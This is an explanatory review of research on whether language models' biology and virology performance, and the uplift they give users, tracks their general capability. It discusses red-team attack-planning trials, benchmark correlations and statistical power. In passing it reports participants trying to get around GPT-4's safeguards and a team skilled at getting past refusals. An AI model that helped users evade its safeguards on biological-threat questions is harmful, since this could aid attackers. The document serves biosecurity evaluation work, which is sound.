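# How the biology and virology performance of general language models tracks their overall capability

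## What is being compared, and how each side is measured

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that read and write text on almost any subject. Each generation has done better than the last at mathematics, programming and the sciences, including biology. Part of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or skill serves both beneficial research and deliberate harm. For example, a method for growing a virus helps a vaccine laboratory and could also help someone planning an attack. Developers and governments therefore want to know whether a model's performance in biology, especially virology, simply follows its general capability (how well it does across many unrelated tests), and whether the benefit to its users grows at the same pace.

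The published results seem hard to reconcile. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the research institute RAND, that teams planning a mock attack did not do significantly better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported gains small enough to be due to chance. By 2025, leading models were outscoring most specialist virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then tested models of that generation with beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Of the beginners given models, 5.2 percent completed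 the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet.

These findings can all be true because the researchers measured different things. In 2024, graders scored written plans and answers. The virology test scores a model working alone. Hong and colleagues counted what people produced in the lab.

### What a general model learns

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions, over trillions of words. The training text mixes textbooks, journal articles, laboratory protocols and students' forum posts about failed cell cultures with novels and computer code. The model gets no separate training in biology at this stage. To predict the next word of a virology paper well, it has to learn some virology, and this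 knowledge is stored in the same numbers as everything else it learns. Later training in step-by-step reasoning or using software also helps with biological problems.

The default expectation is that biology scores rise along with other scores. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about the tests that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio builds, Cai reported that trends in other fields seemed to line up with those in biology. But a developer can remove biology papers from the training text or train the model to decline certain questions, and either step can hold biology scores down while other scores climb.

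A specialised biological design tool is a different kind of system from a general language model. AlphaFold, the best-known example, was trained on protein sequences and structures, and it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. It cannot hold a conversation, and it is of little use to someone who does not know which protein to look at or what to do with the prediction. The two kinds of system are increasingly used together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes general models acting as agents that coordinate several such tools across a whole project. Cai described tests in which general models made tools like AlphaFold easier to use. A general model's biological performance therefore includes its skill at running these tools, but not the accuracy of the tools themselves.

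### From a test score to harm

A virology score matters to a biosecurity official as evidence of the help a model could give. That help matters if a user achieves more with it than without it, and the achievement matters if it leads to real harm. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review that draws on hundreds of papers, is mostly about the gap between benchmark scores and an estimate of real-world risk. The literature it covers includes benchmarks, trials with human participants and experiments in removing knowledge from models, which address different steps between a score and real harm. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals, offers a convenient way to group such work: tests of what a model knows, tests of applied work, tests of what it declines to do, and studies of whether it changes what people can do.

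A knowledge test is a fixed set of questions, while an agentic task has several steps that the model carries out itself with software tools. To interpret a model's score, researchers often give the same questions to trained specialists, whose score is called the expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the baseline is about 22 percent and the best models reach about 52 percent, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The low baseline shows that the questions are hard, but it would change with different specialists, more time or better reference material. Model scores are also uncertain. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* treats them as typically lower bounds, because a determined user can get more out of a model with better prompts, extra tools or further training. The scores can also be too high if the answers have leaked into the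 training text.

Test scores can understate what a model is able to do, because commercial models decline many questions about dangerous biology and most tests give no marks for a refusal. One way to adjust for this is the refusal-corrected score, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model agreed to answer. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, declines 20 and gets 48 right. Its raw score is 48 percent and its refusal-corrected score is 48/80, or 60 percent. If its successor declines 40 and gets 39 right, the raw score falls to 39 percent while the corrected score rises to 65 percent. Raw scores alone would make the newer model look worse at biology. However, models do not decline at random, and if they skip the hardest questions, the corrected score is too high. Testers can avoid this problem when a developer gives them access to a version without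 safeguards, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense for beginners working at a computer. Measuring uplift takes a control group that works without the model, and researchers assign people to the two groups at random so that the groups start out alike. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with models completed the main sequence, as did 5 of 76 in the control group. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the control rate, but nine successes in all are too few to show that the models did harm. The data were compatible with anything from a large loss to a gain of about two and a half times, so "no significant effect"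 here does not mean "no effect".

It is also getting harder to keep control groups from using AI. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, but 4 of the 76 control participants still reported using AI tools occasionally. The label "novice" also needs scrutiny. It normally means a participant with little or no laboratory training in biology. The laboratory trial admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, though half of them came from biological fields. The less experienced group in OpenAI's trial had taken at least one university biology course and was better educated than the researchers had intended. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work. It recommends reporting uplift separately for users of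 different expertise, and measuring information finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

Physical work happens in a wet lab, where people handle cells, DNA and liquids. It depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as judging by eye whether cells look healthy. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reserve the term "real uplift" for cases where a model raises a beginner's practical skill to the point of competence. Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the phrase covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner learns manual techniques like pipetting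 in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but takes years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual covers. Failure in the lab also doesn't prove that a beginner lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

No experiment measures the last link, from what a user achieves to real harm, and none ethically could. Researchers can only reason about who might attempt an attack and how. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that existing tests arguably miss the physical bottlenecks that sceptics base their case on. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues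 (2025) call for both a sound account of how AI could raise the risk and a robust way of testing that account. SecureBio observes that even an actual attack might not settle the matter, since investigators would have to work out whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model.

Success rates on single steps can be a poor guide to success on a whole project. Suppose a project has five necessary steps, and success at one does not affect the odds at the next. Someone with an 80 percent chance at each step completes the project 33 percent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). At 90 percent per step, the figure is 59 percent, so a modest gain at every step nearly doubles the completion rate. But if a model makes four of the steps certain and leaves the remaining one at 5 percent, the project still succeeds only 5 percent of the time. Real projects are less simple, since people retry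 and learn as they go. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a set of agentic biology tasks, recommends matching the tasks in a benchmark to the steps of a pathway, so that the results together give an estimate for the whole. The example above is a reason to follow that advice.

### Four meanings of "tracks"

People who say that biology performance tracks general capability may mean any of four things, and they often cite evidence for one to support another.

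The most modest claim is that models rank in much the same order on biology as on general capability. General capability is usually measured with a capability index, a single scale that combines scores on many benchmarks. A rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Many strong general models doing badly in biology, or many weak ones doing well, would be evidence against the claim. Models have improved at nearly everything since 2023, so a comparison that spans several years will show a high correlation even if the two abilities have little to do with each other. Comparing models of about the same age is a stricter test.

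Models can rank in the same order on two tests even if their scores improve much more on one than on the other. Three models that score 40, 60 and 80 on general tests and 50, 51 and 52 in biology have a perfect rank correlation, yet their biology scores barely differ. Comparing rates of progress requires a common scale, because ten points on one test and ten points on another are not the same amount of progress. Item response theory, which Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied to biology tests in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, partly provides one. In its simplest form, it assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one with one more unit of ability is right 73 percent of the time. A question far below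 every model's ability no longer separates them. Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks had become uninformative and that recent gains were mostly on the difficult ones. A whole test is saturated when scores are too high to separate models. If biology scores stay flat while a general capability index rises, this is therefore evidence against equal rates only if the biology test is not saturated.

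Biology performance might keep pace with overall capability on average and still advance in jumps. To check for jumps, testers have to give successive models the same tasks under the same conditions, because a change in prompts, tools or refusals between rounds can look like a jump in ability. A single release far above the earlier trend, by more than the noise in the test, would refute the claim that biology performance rises smoothly. SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. Even predictable progress on benchmarks can lead to a sudden change in the world. SecureBio cites coding agents as an example, since they were adopted very quickly once they were good enough for real programming work. Nobody knows at what level of ability a similar change might happen in biology.

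The most important claim for safety is that people using the models also get better results as the models improve. One trial cannot settle this, because a trend takes at least two data points. Refuting it would require trials in which similar participants attempt the same tasks with successive generations of models, with enough participants to detect a worthwhile gain, and in which uplift does not grow. SecureBio estimates that an adequately sized laboratory trial would cost millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for developing a benchmark, and thinks researchers might manage one such trial a year. It would like to find "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict trial results well enough to substitute for them between trials.

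Turner and colleagues are about to test part of that connection, with a $3.4 million grant that the UVA School of Data Science announced in *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). They plan to have roughly 150 students write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols, some with a leading model and some with a web search. Staff at Signature Science, the project's industry partner, will then test the protocols on harmless organisms and standard cell lines without knowing which group wrote them. Because professionals will do the bench work, the students' own lab skills will not affect whether a protocol fails.

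## The null results of 2024: planning trials by RAND and OpenAI

Before the RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024, a classroom exercise had suggested that chatbots could help students with no scientific training plan an attack. But Peppin and colleagues point out that the exercise had no internet-only group, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. The two trials each included one, and neither found a significant benefit. They tested models from 2023, which newer systems surpassed long ago, so their results provide a baseline for measuring a trend but don't show what current models can do.

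### RAND's red teams

Mouton and colleagues recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and put them in 15 teams of three. Each team played an attacker, which security researchers call red-teaming, in one of four scenarios involving a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region or a private military company. Teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan that fitted their scenario's aims and resources, and did no laboratory work.

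The main comparison involved twelve of the teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. The report does not identify the two models, which dated from the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned teams to scenarios and conditions. They suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone used to working with language models.

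Four experts in biology and four in security then judged how feasible each plan was, on a scale from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 meant a plan was untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. The experts scored the plans separately, met for two days to discuss their differences, and scored them again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. This lowers the score of a lopsided plan, since an attack fails if either half of it fails. A plan with 3 on both counts gets a viability of 3, while a plan with 5 and 1 gets only 2.2.

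| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points below them, but neither gap was significant. No plan in the trial reached the satisfactory range.

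Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully assist with planning a biological attack. They had not measured how far the task exceeded the models' abilities, and they cautioned that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's trial had measured only the quality of written plans. Walsh (2024), who reviewed both trials for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that despite these caveats RAND had overstated its finding when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by non-state actors.

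The models' responses in the chat logs may partly explain the small difference. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its teams went back to searching the web. One team found it hard to use even as a research assistant. If a model mostly refuses to help, its users will score about the same as people without it, no matter how good the model is at biology. LLM B refused less often, but it gave its answers in small pieces and made mistakes. Checking its answers took time, and some teams may not have done so. The trial therefore measured how much two models with safeguards helped their users. Mouton and colleagues left open what the same models could have done without safeguards.

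Differences between the teams were much larger than any difference between the conditions. Besides the twelve main teams, the researchers set up three with unusual backgrounds, all working on scenario 3. Two had operational experience but very little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models, including ways of getting past refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the best of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to diligent reading of the scientific literature, not to help from the model. The score is also probably too high, because only four experts judged that plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, three teams with the same model and the same scenario scored 1.25, 3.24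 and 5.24. Walsh concluded that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot. A spread of four points also makes an effect of a few tenths of a point nearly impossible to detect.

### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students, all working individually. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each of five stages in creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Each task involved a different agent so that no participant would learn a complete method. RAND had given its teams weeks, but OpenAI gave participants up to five hours, and they typically finished in about three.

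The study measured five outcomes. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it contained the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how hard they found it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 raised students' accuracy to that of experts who had only the internet. OpenAI saw no clear difference in innovation, time or difficulty. It also warned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect how much people wrote down, since models produce long answers and a person searching the web does not record every useful detail.

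The experts' larger gain could come from their expertise, from the model they used, or from both, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The students had the standard version, and some of them spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. An automated text search found refusals in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and about 1 percent of the experts'. Both groups probably gained less than they could have, because neither version could browse the web or run data analysis and some participants with access to the model never used it.

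OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but this depended on how it ran the tests. It compared the groups separately on five measures, for each of five tasks and two levels of expertise, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three of these would come out significant by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI applied the standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, each p-value would have to be below 0.001. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

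Walsh reported that the main complaint about the study was the correction mentioned in that footnote. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction is meant for researchers who run many unrelated comparisons without a hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate, and he thought a single uncorrected test was the right way to answer it. He also pointed out that on all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. On one task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4, compared with 1 of 25 without it.

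Marcus is right that 50 separate tests were a poor way to answer one question. Adding up each participant's five accuracy scores evens out some of the luck in each task, so a test on the total is more likely to detect a real effect. His other arguments are weaker. If GPT-4 had no effect and five of the 50 experts were going to pass that one task anyway, at least four of the five would be in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. He compares the result on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to have abler biologists, it would tend to lead on every one. Choosing total accuracy after the results are known is also risky. The fairest reading is that OpenAI found a probable modest benefit for experts using an unrestricted model. Its own summary, "at most a mild uplift", is close to that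 and is not a finding of no effect.

### The smallest effect each trial could detect

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if a real effect of a certain size exists. Power increases with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and decreases when scores vary more between participants or the threshold for significance is stricter. A trial with low power will usually miss a real effect, so a null result from it is weak evidence that no effect exists.

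The twelve scores in RAND's main comparison are enough to work out what that trial could have detected. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, was 0.583 for the four internet-only teams and 0.995 for the eight teams with a model. From these one can calculate the standard error, which is roughly how far the gap between the two averages would stray through luck alone:

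√(0.583²/4 + 0.995²/8) ≈ 0.46 points

With so few teams, a gap has to be about 2.2 standard errors to be significant, or about 1.0 point, which is also the figure Mouton and colleagues give. But even if the models had really improved plans by 1.0 point, the observed gap would have fallen below the threshold by chance about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, a common target, the true improvement would have had to be about 1.4 points. That would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.9, out of the untenable range and well into the problematic one.

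By the same arithmetic, the data fit true effects from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. That range includes a gain of half a point, so the trial is of little use to anyone who would worry about a gain of that size.

Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so halving the smallest detectable difference would have taken four times as many teams. Mouton and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large, but the square-root rule gives about 21 times, or roughly 250 teams.

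OpenAI's trial had larger groups, but OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects. In a single comparison between two groups of 25, at the usual significance threshold, the true gain must be about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Correcting for 50 comparisons raises that to about 1.2. OpenAI also doubted that standard statistical methods suited the purpose. These methods guard mainly against false alarms, but in a test meant to give early warning of a dangerous model, missing a danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

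The scoring also made small effects harder to find. In OpenAI's trial, an answer that missed an early step earned no points for later ones. Walsh notes that a participant who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule makes practical sense because a failed first step stops a real project, but it hides partial help from a model. RAND's single viability score had a similar drawback, because two plans could get the same score for quite different reasons. Walsh suggested comparing why plans failed as well as how they scored.

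He also questioned how far the results apply to other threats and other models. He objected that OpenAI used only one scenario, which is not quite fair because each task concerned a different agent. Still, one task per stage is a small sample. His objection that RAND did not name its models is stronger, because without the names nobody can study trends by placing the models on a capability index or repeating the trial with their successors.

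Low statistical power has remained a problem. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial for 90 percent power, but so few people in the control group succeeded that the trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds of success was only about 36 percent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that large trials cost so much that evaluators may have to settle for small ones, and advises them not to overstate the results.

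### How the null results held up

Many readers found the 2024 results reassuring. That January, a US government commission on biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. In July, Meta reported a third null result in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack, and those with Llama 3 did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Meta gave its models more to work with than OpenAI did, letting them search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of scientific papers loaded in advance.

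In 2025, Peppin and colleagues wrote that the available evidence suggested no meaningful increase in risk from the language models then in public use. This was a fair description of what the trials had reported, but it went too far as an inference about risk, because failing to detect a benefit does not show that the benefit is small. The studies were also not fully independent of one another. Peppin and colleagues point out that Gryphon Scientific had a part in several of them. Gryphon supplied two of RAND's eight judges and many of its participants, and it wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks.

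Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, reached the opposite conclusion about models from 2024 in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They held long conversations with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task. They argued that earlier safety assessments had relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Unlike Mouton and colleagues, they had no control group and steered the conversations themselves, which could explain much of the disagreement. Their work is evidence of what the models could do for a capable questioner, but it does not measure how much a less capable user would gain over a web search.

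Larger trials and newer models have not settled the matter for planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a far bigger exercise, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. They found no material benefit in biology, but they set a high bar. A gain had to survive a Bonferroni correction and cover at least a tenth of the scale, both when people drafted a plan with the model and when they revised one. The AI company Reflection ran a small planning trial for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), comparing its own model with a Chinese one, Kimi K3. It concluded that neither gives novices material help, but the trial cannot support so firm a conclusion because, as Reflection acknowledges, the sample was small and there was a significant outlier.

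The change since 2024 is clear on other kinds of work. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with newer models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That figure and OpenAI's 0.25 points don't establish a trend, because the tasks, participants and scales were all different. But the null results of 2024 are not evidence about the models of 2026.

### Esvelt's proposal that help comes in stages

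A model may be capable of an insight that most of its users never get from it. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested this with a threat that no model could have read about. He had worked on a 299-page report on the dangers of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. Before the report came out in December 2024, he asked twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew its findings, to predict what would happen if someone created and released such a bacterium. Ten had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, two had only web search, and everyone had an hour.

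Esvelt scored the answers out of 100 against the report's conclusions. The ten people with the model averaged 28.5, and the two without it averaged 43.5. He also scored a 2010 magazine article on a related subject as a baseline, and it got 36. Because one group had only two people, the difference between the averages is not meaningful. The model did not visibly help its users, and it often misled them with a confident early claim that the bacterium could not grow.

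Then Esvelt questioned the models himself for 15 minutes each, trying not to give anything away. Claude 3.5 Sonnet now scored 80. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and less capable model, scored 5 and kept repeating its mistaken view even when he asked it several times to explain. Biologists had achieved 28.5 with Sonnet, and the difference lay in who was asking. Esvelt pressed for examples and asked the model to reconsider whether its answers were right or wrong, while most participants accepted its first answer.

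From this he proposed four stages. At Stage 1, a model cannot reason correctly about a threat even with guidance from an expert who already understands it. At Stage 2, it can do so with that guidance. At Stage 3, it can reveal the threat to an expert who is unaware of it, and at Stage 4, to a person with no relevant skill. In his test, Haiku was at Stage 1 and Sonnet at Stage 2. If the proposal is right, developers could get early warning by having experts who know of an unpublished threat test each new model, because the model would answer them correctly before it could reveal the threat to anyone else.

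The proposal could also explain why test scores rose while trials found null results. A model's biological reasoning can improve a great deal, from 5 to 80 in this case, before a typical user gets better results. The OpenAI trial loosely fits that pattern, since experts gained more than students, but the experts had an unrestricted model, which could explain the difference just as well.

Esvelt calls his experiment a case study, and the evidence is thin. It covers one threat and two models from the same company. He could not rule out that his questions had leaked hints, or that Sonnet had received better ones than Haiku. Copies of Sonnet also did the grading. No model in the test reached Stage 3 or 4, so those stages are conjecture. He expects real models to differ by degrees and from one threat to another. He adds that a model could skip from Stage 1 to Stage 3 in a single generation. To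 a biologist unaware of the threat, that would look like a sudden jump, even if the model's general capability had risen no faster than before.

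## Hazardous-knowledge scores and general capability scores across many models

A trial with human participants can cover only one or two models. Test questions are much cheaper to run, so researchers can give dozens of models the same questions and check whether those with the highest general capability scores also score highest on dangerous biology. Such comparisons mainly test the modest claim that models rank in much the same order on both.

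### From a table of scores to one number

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of hazardous-knowledge and general capability scores while investigating whether tests advertised as measuring safety really measured general capability. They suspected that many did, which would let a developer present a more capable model as a safer one. To test this, they needed a single general capability score for each model.

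They began with a table of scores, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of twelve benchmarks, which covered everyday reasoning, mathematics, medical exam questions and academic knowledge. They rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce larger differences. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score.

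If all twelve benchmarks had equal weight, each weight would be 1/√12, or about 0.29. A model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would then score 12 × 0.29, or about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the sample, scored 4.85, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The method actually gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, adamk explained in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the work by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024). A plain average would probably have led to similar results, adamk added.

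The capability score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results. If the twelve tests had been unrelated, the figure for 26 models would have been only about 20 percent, by chance. A chat model of that period that was good at mathematics was therefore usually also good at medical questions and everyday reasoning.

### Hazardous biology on WMDP

Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on each safety test. One of these tests was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its biology part has 1,273 questions. The test is a "proxy" because its developers removed the most sensitive material before publishing it, so a score reflects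 knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Researchers also use it to check "unlearning" methods, which try to remove such knowledge from a trained model. According to Epoch AI, many of its questions look more like a science quiz than real laboratory work.

On the biology part of WMDP, hazardous knowledge and general capability had a correlation of 0.875, so more capable models tended to know more about hazardous biology. Ren and colleagues reported the figure as −0.875 because they scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model, and on WMDP they counted less knowledge as safer. With the sign also reversed, the correlations for chemistry and cybersecurity were 0.811 and 0.860. Biology scores followed training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, even more closely, at 0.911.

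These correlations are high. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues also mention that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.815. The comparison favors WMDP slightly, because a score that combines twelve tests contains less noise than a single test, and less noise means higher correlations. The wide range of model sizes also raised the correlations. The smallest model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the largest had more than a hundred times as many, and almost any test of knowledge would put models that far apart in the right order.

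In the same comment thread, a reader called shash42 objected that such a correlation describes the particular models tested and is little evidence about the test itself. If developers adopted unlearning, the most capable models might do badly on WMDP and the correlation would change sign. Anyone could also weaken the correlation by including more models with safety measures. In reply, adamk agreed that the results depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and said that the paper did not claim they would hold for later models. In adamk's view, the method made most sense for models with the same kind of training, or even from the same family.

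The objection is sound, and it limits what readers can conclude from the 0.875 now. The figure is based on openly available models from 2023 and early 2024, all far weaker than current systems. It is good evidence that more capable models in that period usually had more hazardous knowledge as well.

### Protocol tests and reasoning models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared 18 newer models in July 2025, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 21 settings in all. By then WMDP was close to saturated. Every setting beat the expert baseline of 60.5 percent on the biology part, with scores from 71.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 87.7 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. That baseline is weak because it comes from only two specialists working without reference material.

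The lab also used two tests that are closer to laboratory work. BioLP-Bench has 800 cases in which a model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail. ProtocolQA, part of the larger LAB-Bench collection, consists of multiple-choice questions about how to fix a procedure that has gone wrong.

Shanghai AI Lab plotted each model's capability against a "safety score", which was its average error rate on these two tests. As with Ren and colleagues, a model that is worse at biology counts as safer. o4-mini got 45.1 percent of BioLP-Bench and 64.8 percent of ProtocolQA right, so its error rates were 54.9 and 35.2 percent, which average to a safety score of 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B got 2.3 and 46.3 percent right, for a safety score of 0.76. More capable models generally made fewer errors, so the points on the plot slope downwards.

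This is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of the capability score comes from biology tests. The lab averaged general benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and reasoning with five other parts of LAB-Bench. The plot therefore partly compares biology scores with other biology scores, and it would slope downwards somewhat even if general capability had no connection with laboratory troubleshooting.

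The lab found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, often made fewer errors on the protocol tests than standard models of similar capability. The clearest evidence comes from models it tested both without and with reasoning, and the table gives their percentages of correct answers in that order. The two DeepSeek models are separate releases, so they may differ in other ways too.

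| Model | WMDP biology | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3 → 87.1 | 28.0 → 30.3 | 63.0 → 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.0 → 78.6 | 9.1 → 12.2 | 29.6 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 82.9 → 83.4 | 15.4 → 18.9 | 46.3 → 63.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 84.4 → 86.3 | 11.4 → 20.9 | 48.1 → 76.9 |

Reasoning added less than two points to WMDP scores but between 10 and 29 points to ProtocolQA scores. Thinking for longer rarely helps a model recall a fact, but it can help with troubleshooting, which requires working out which of several explanations fits. General scores also rose. Qwen3 8B, for example, went from 20.0 to 56.7 percent on a set of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. On WMDP alone, biology performance would appear to have stopped keeping up with general capability, because the gains came on troubleshooting questions, which WMDP rarely includes.

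### How a capability index works

Ren and colleagues' method requires a score for every model on every test. Over several years that becomes impossible, because nobody runs the newest models on tests they would all ace, or old models on tests they would fail completely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works even when scores are missing. The research group Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper's version combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with most model–benchmark pairs missing.

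The method gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty and a slope, and it predicts scores with one formula:

expected score = logistic(slope × (model ability − test difficulty))

Here logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve that item response theory applies to single questions. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

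A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they share no tests. If model A took only test 1 and model B took only test 2, the results of a third model that took both tests link them, and hundreds of overlapping results make such links strong. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute.

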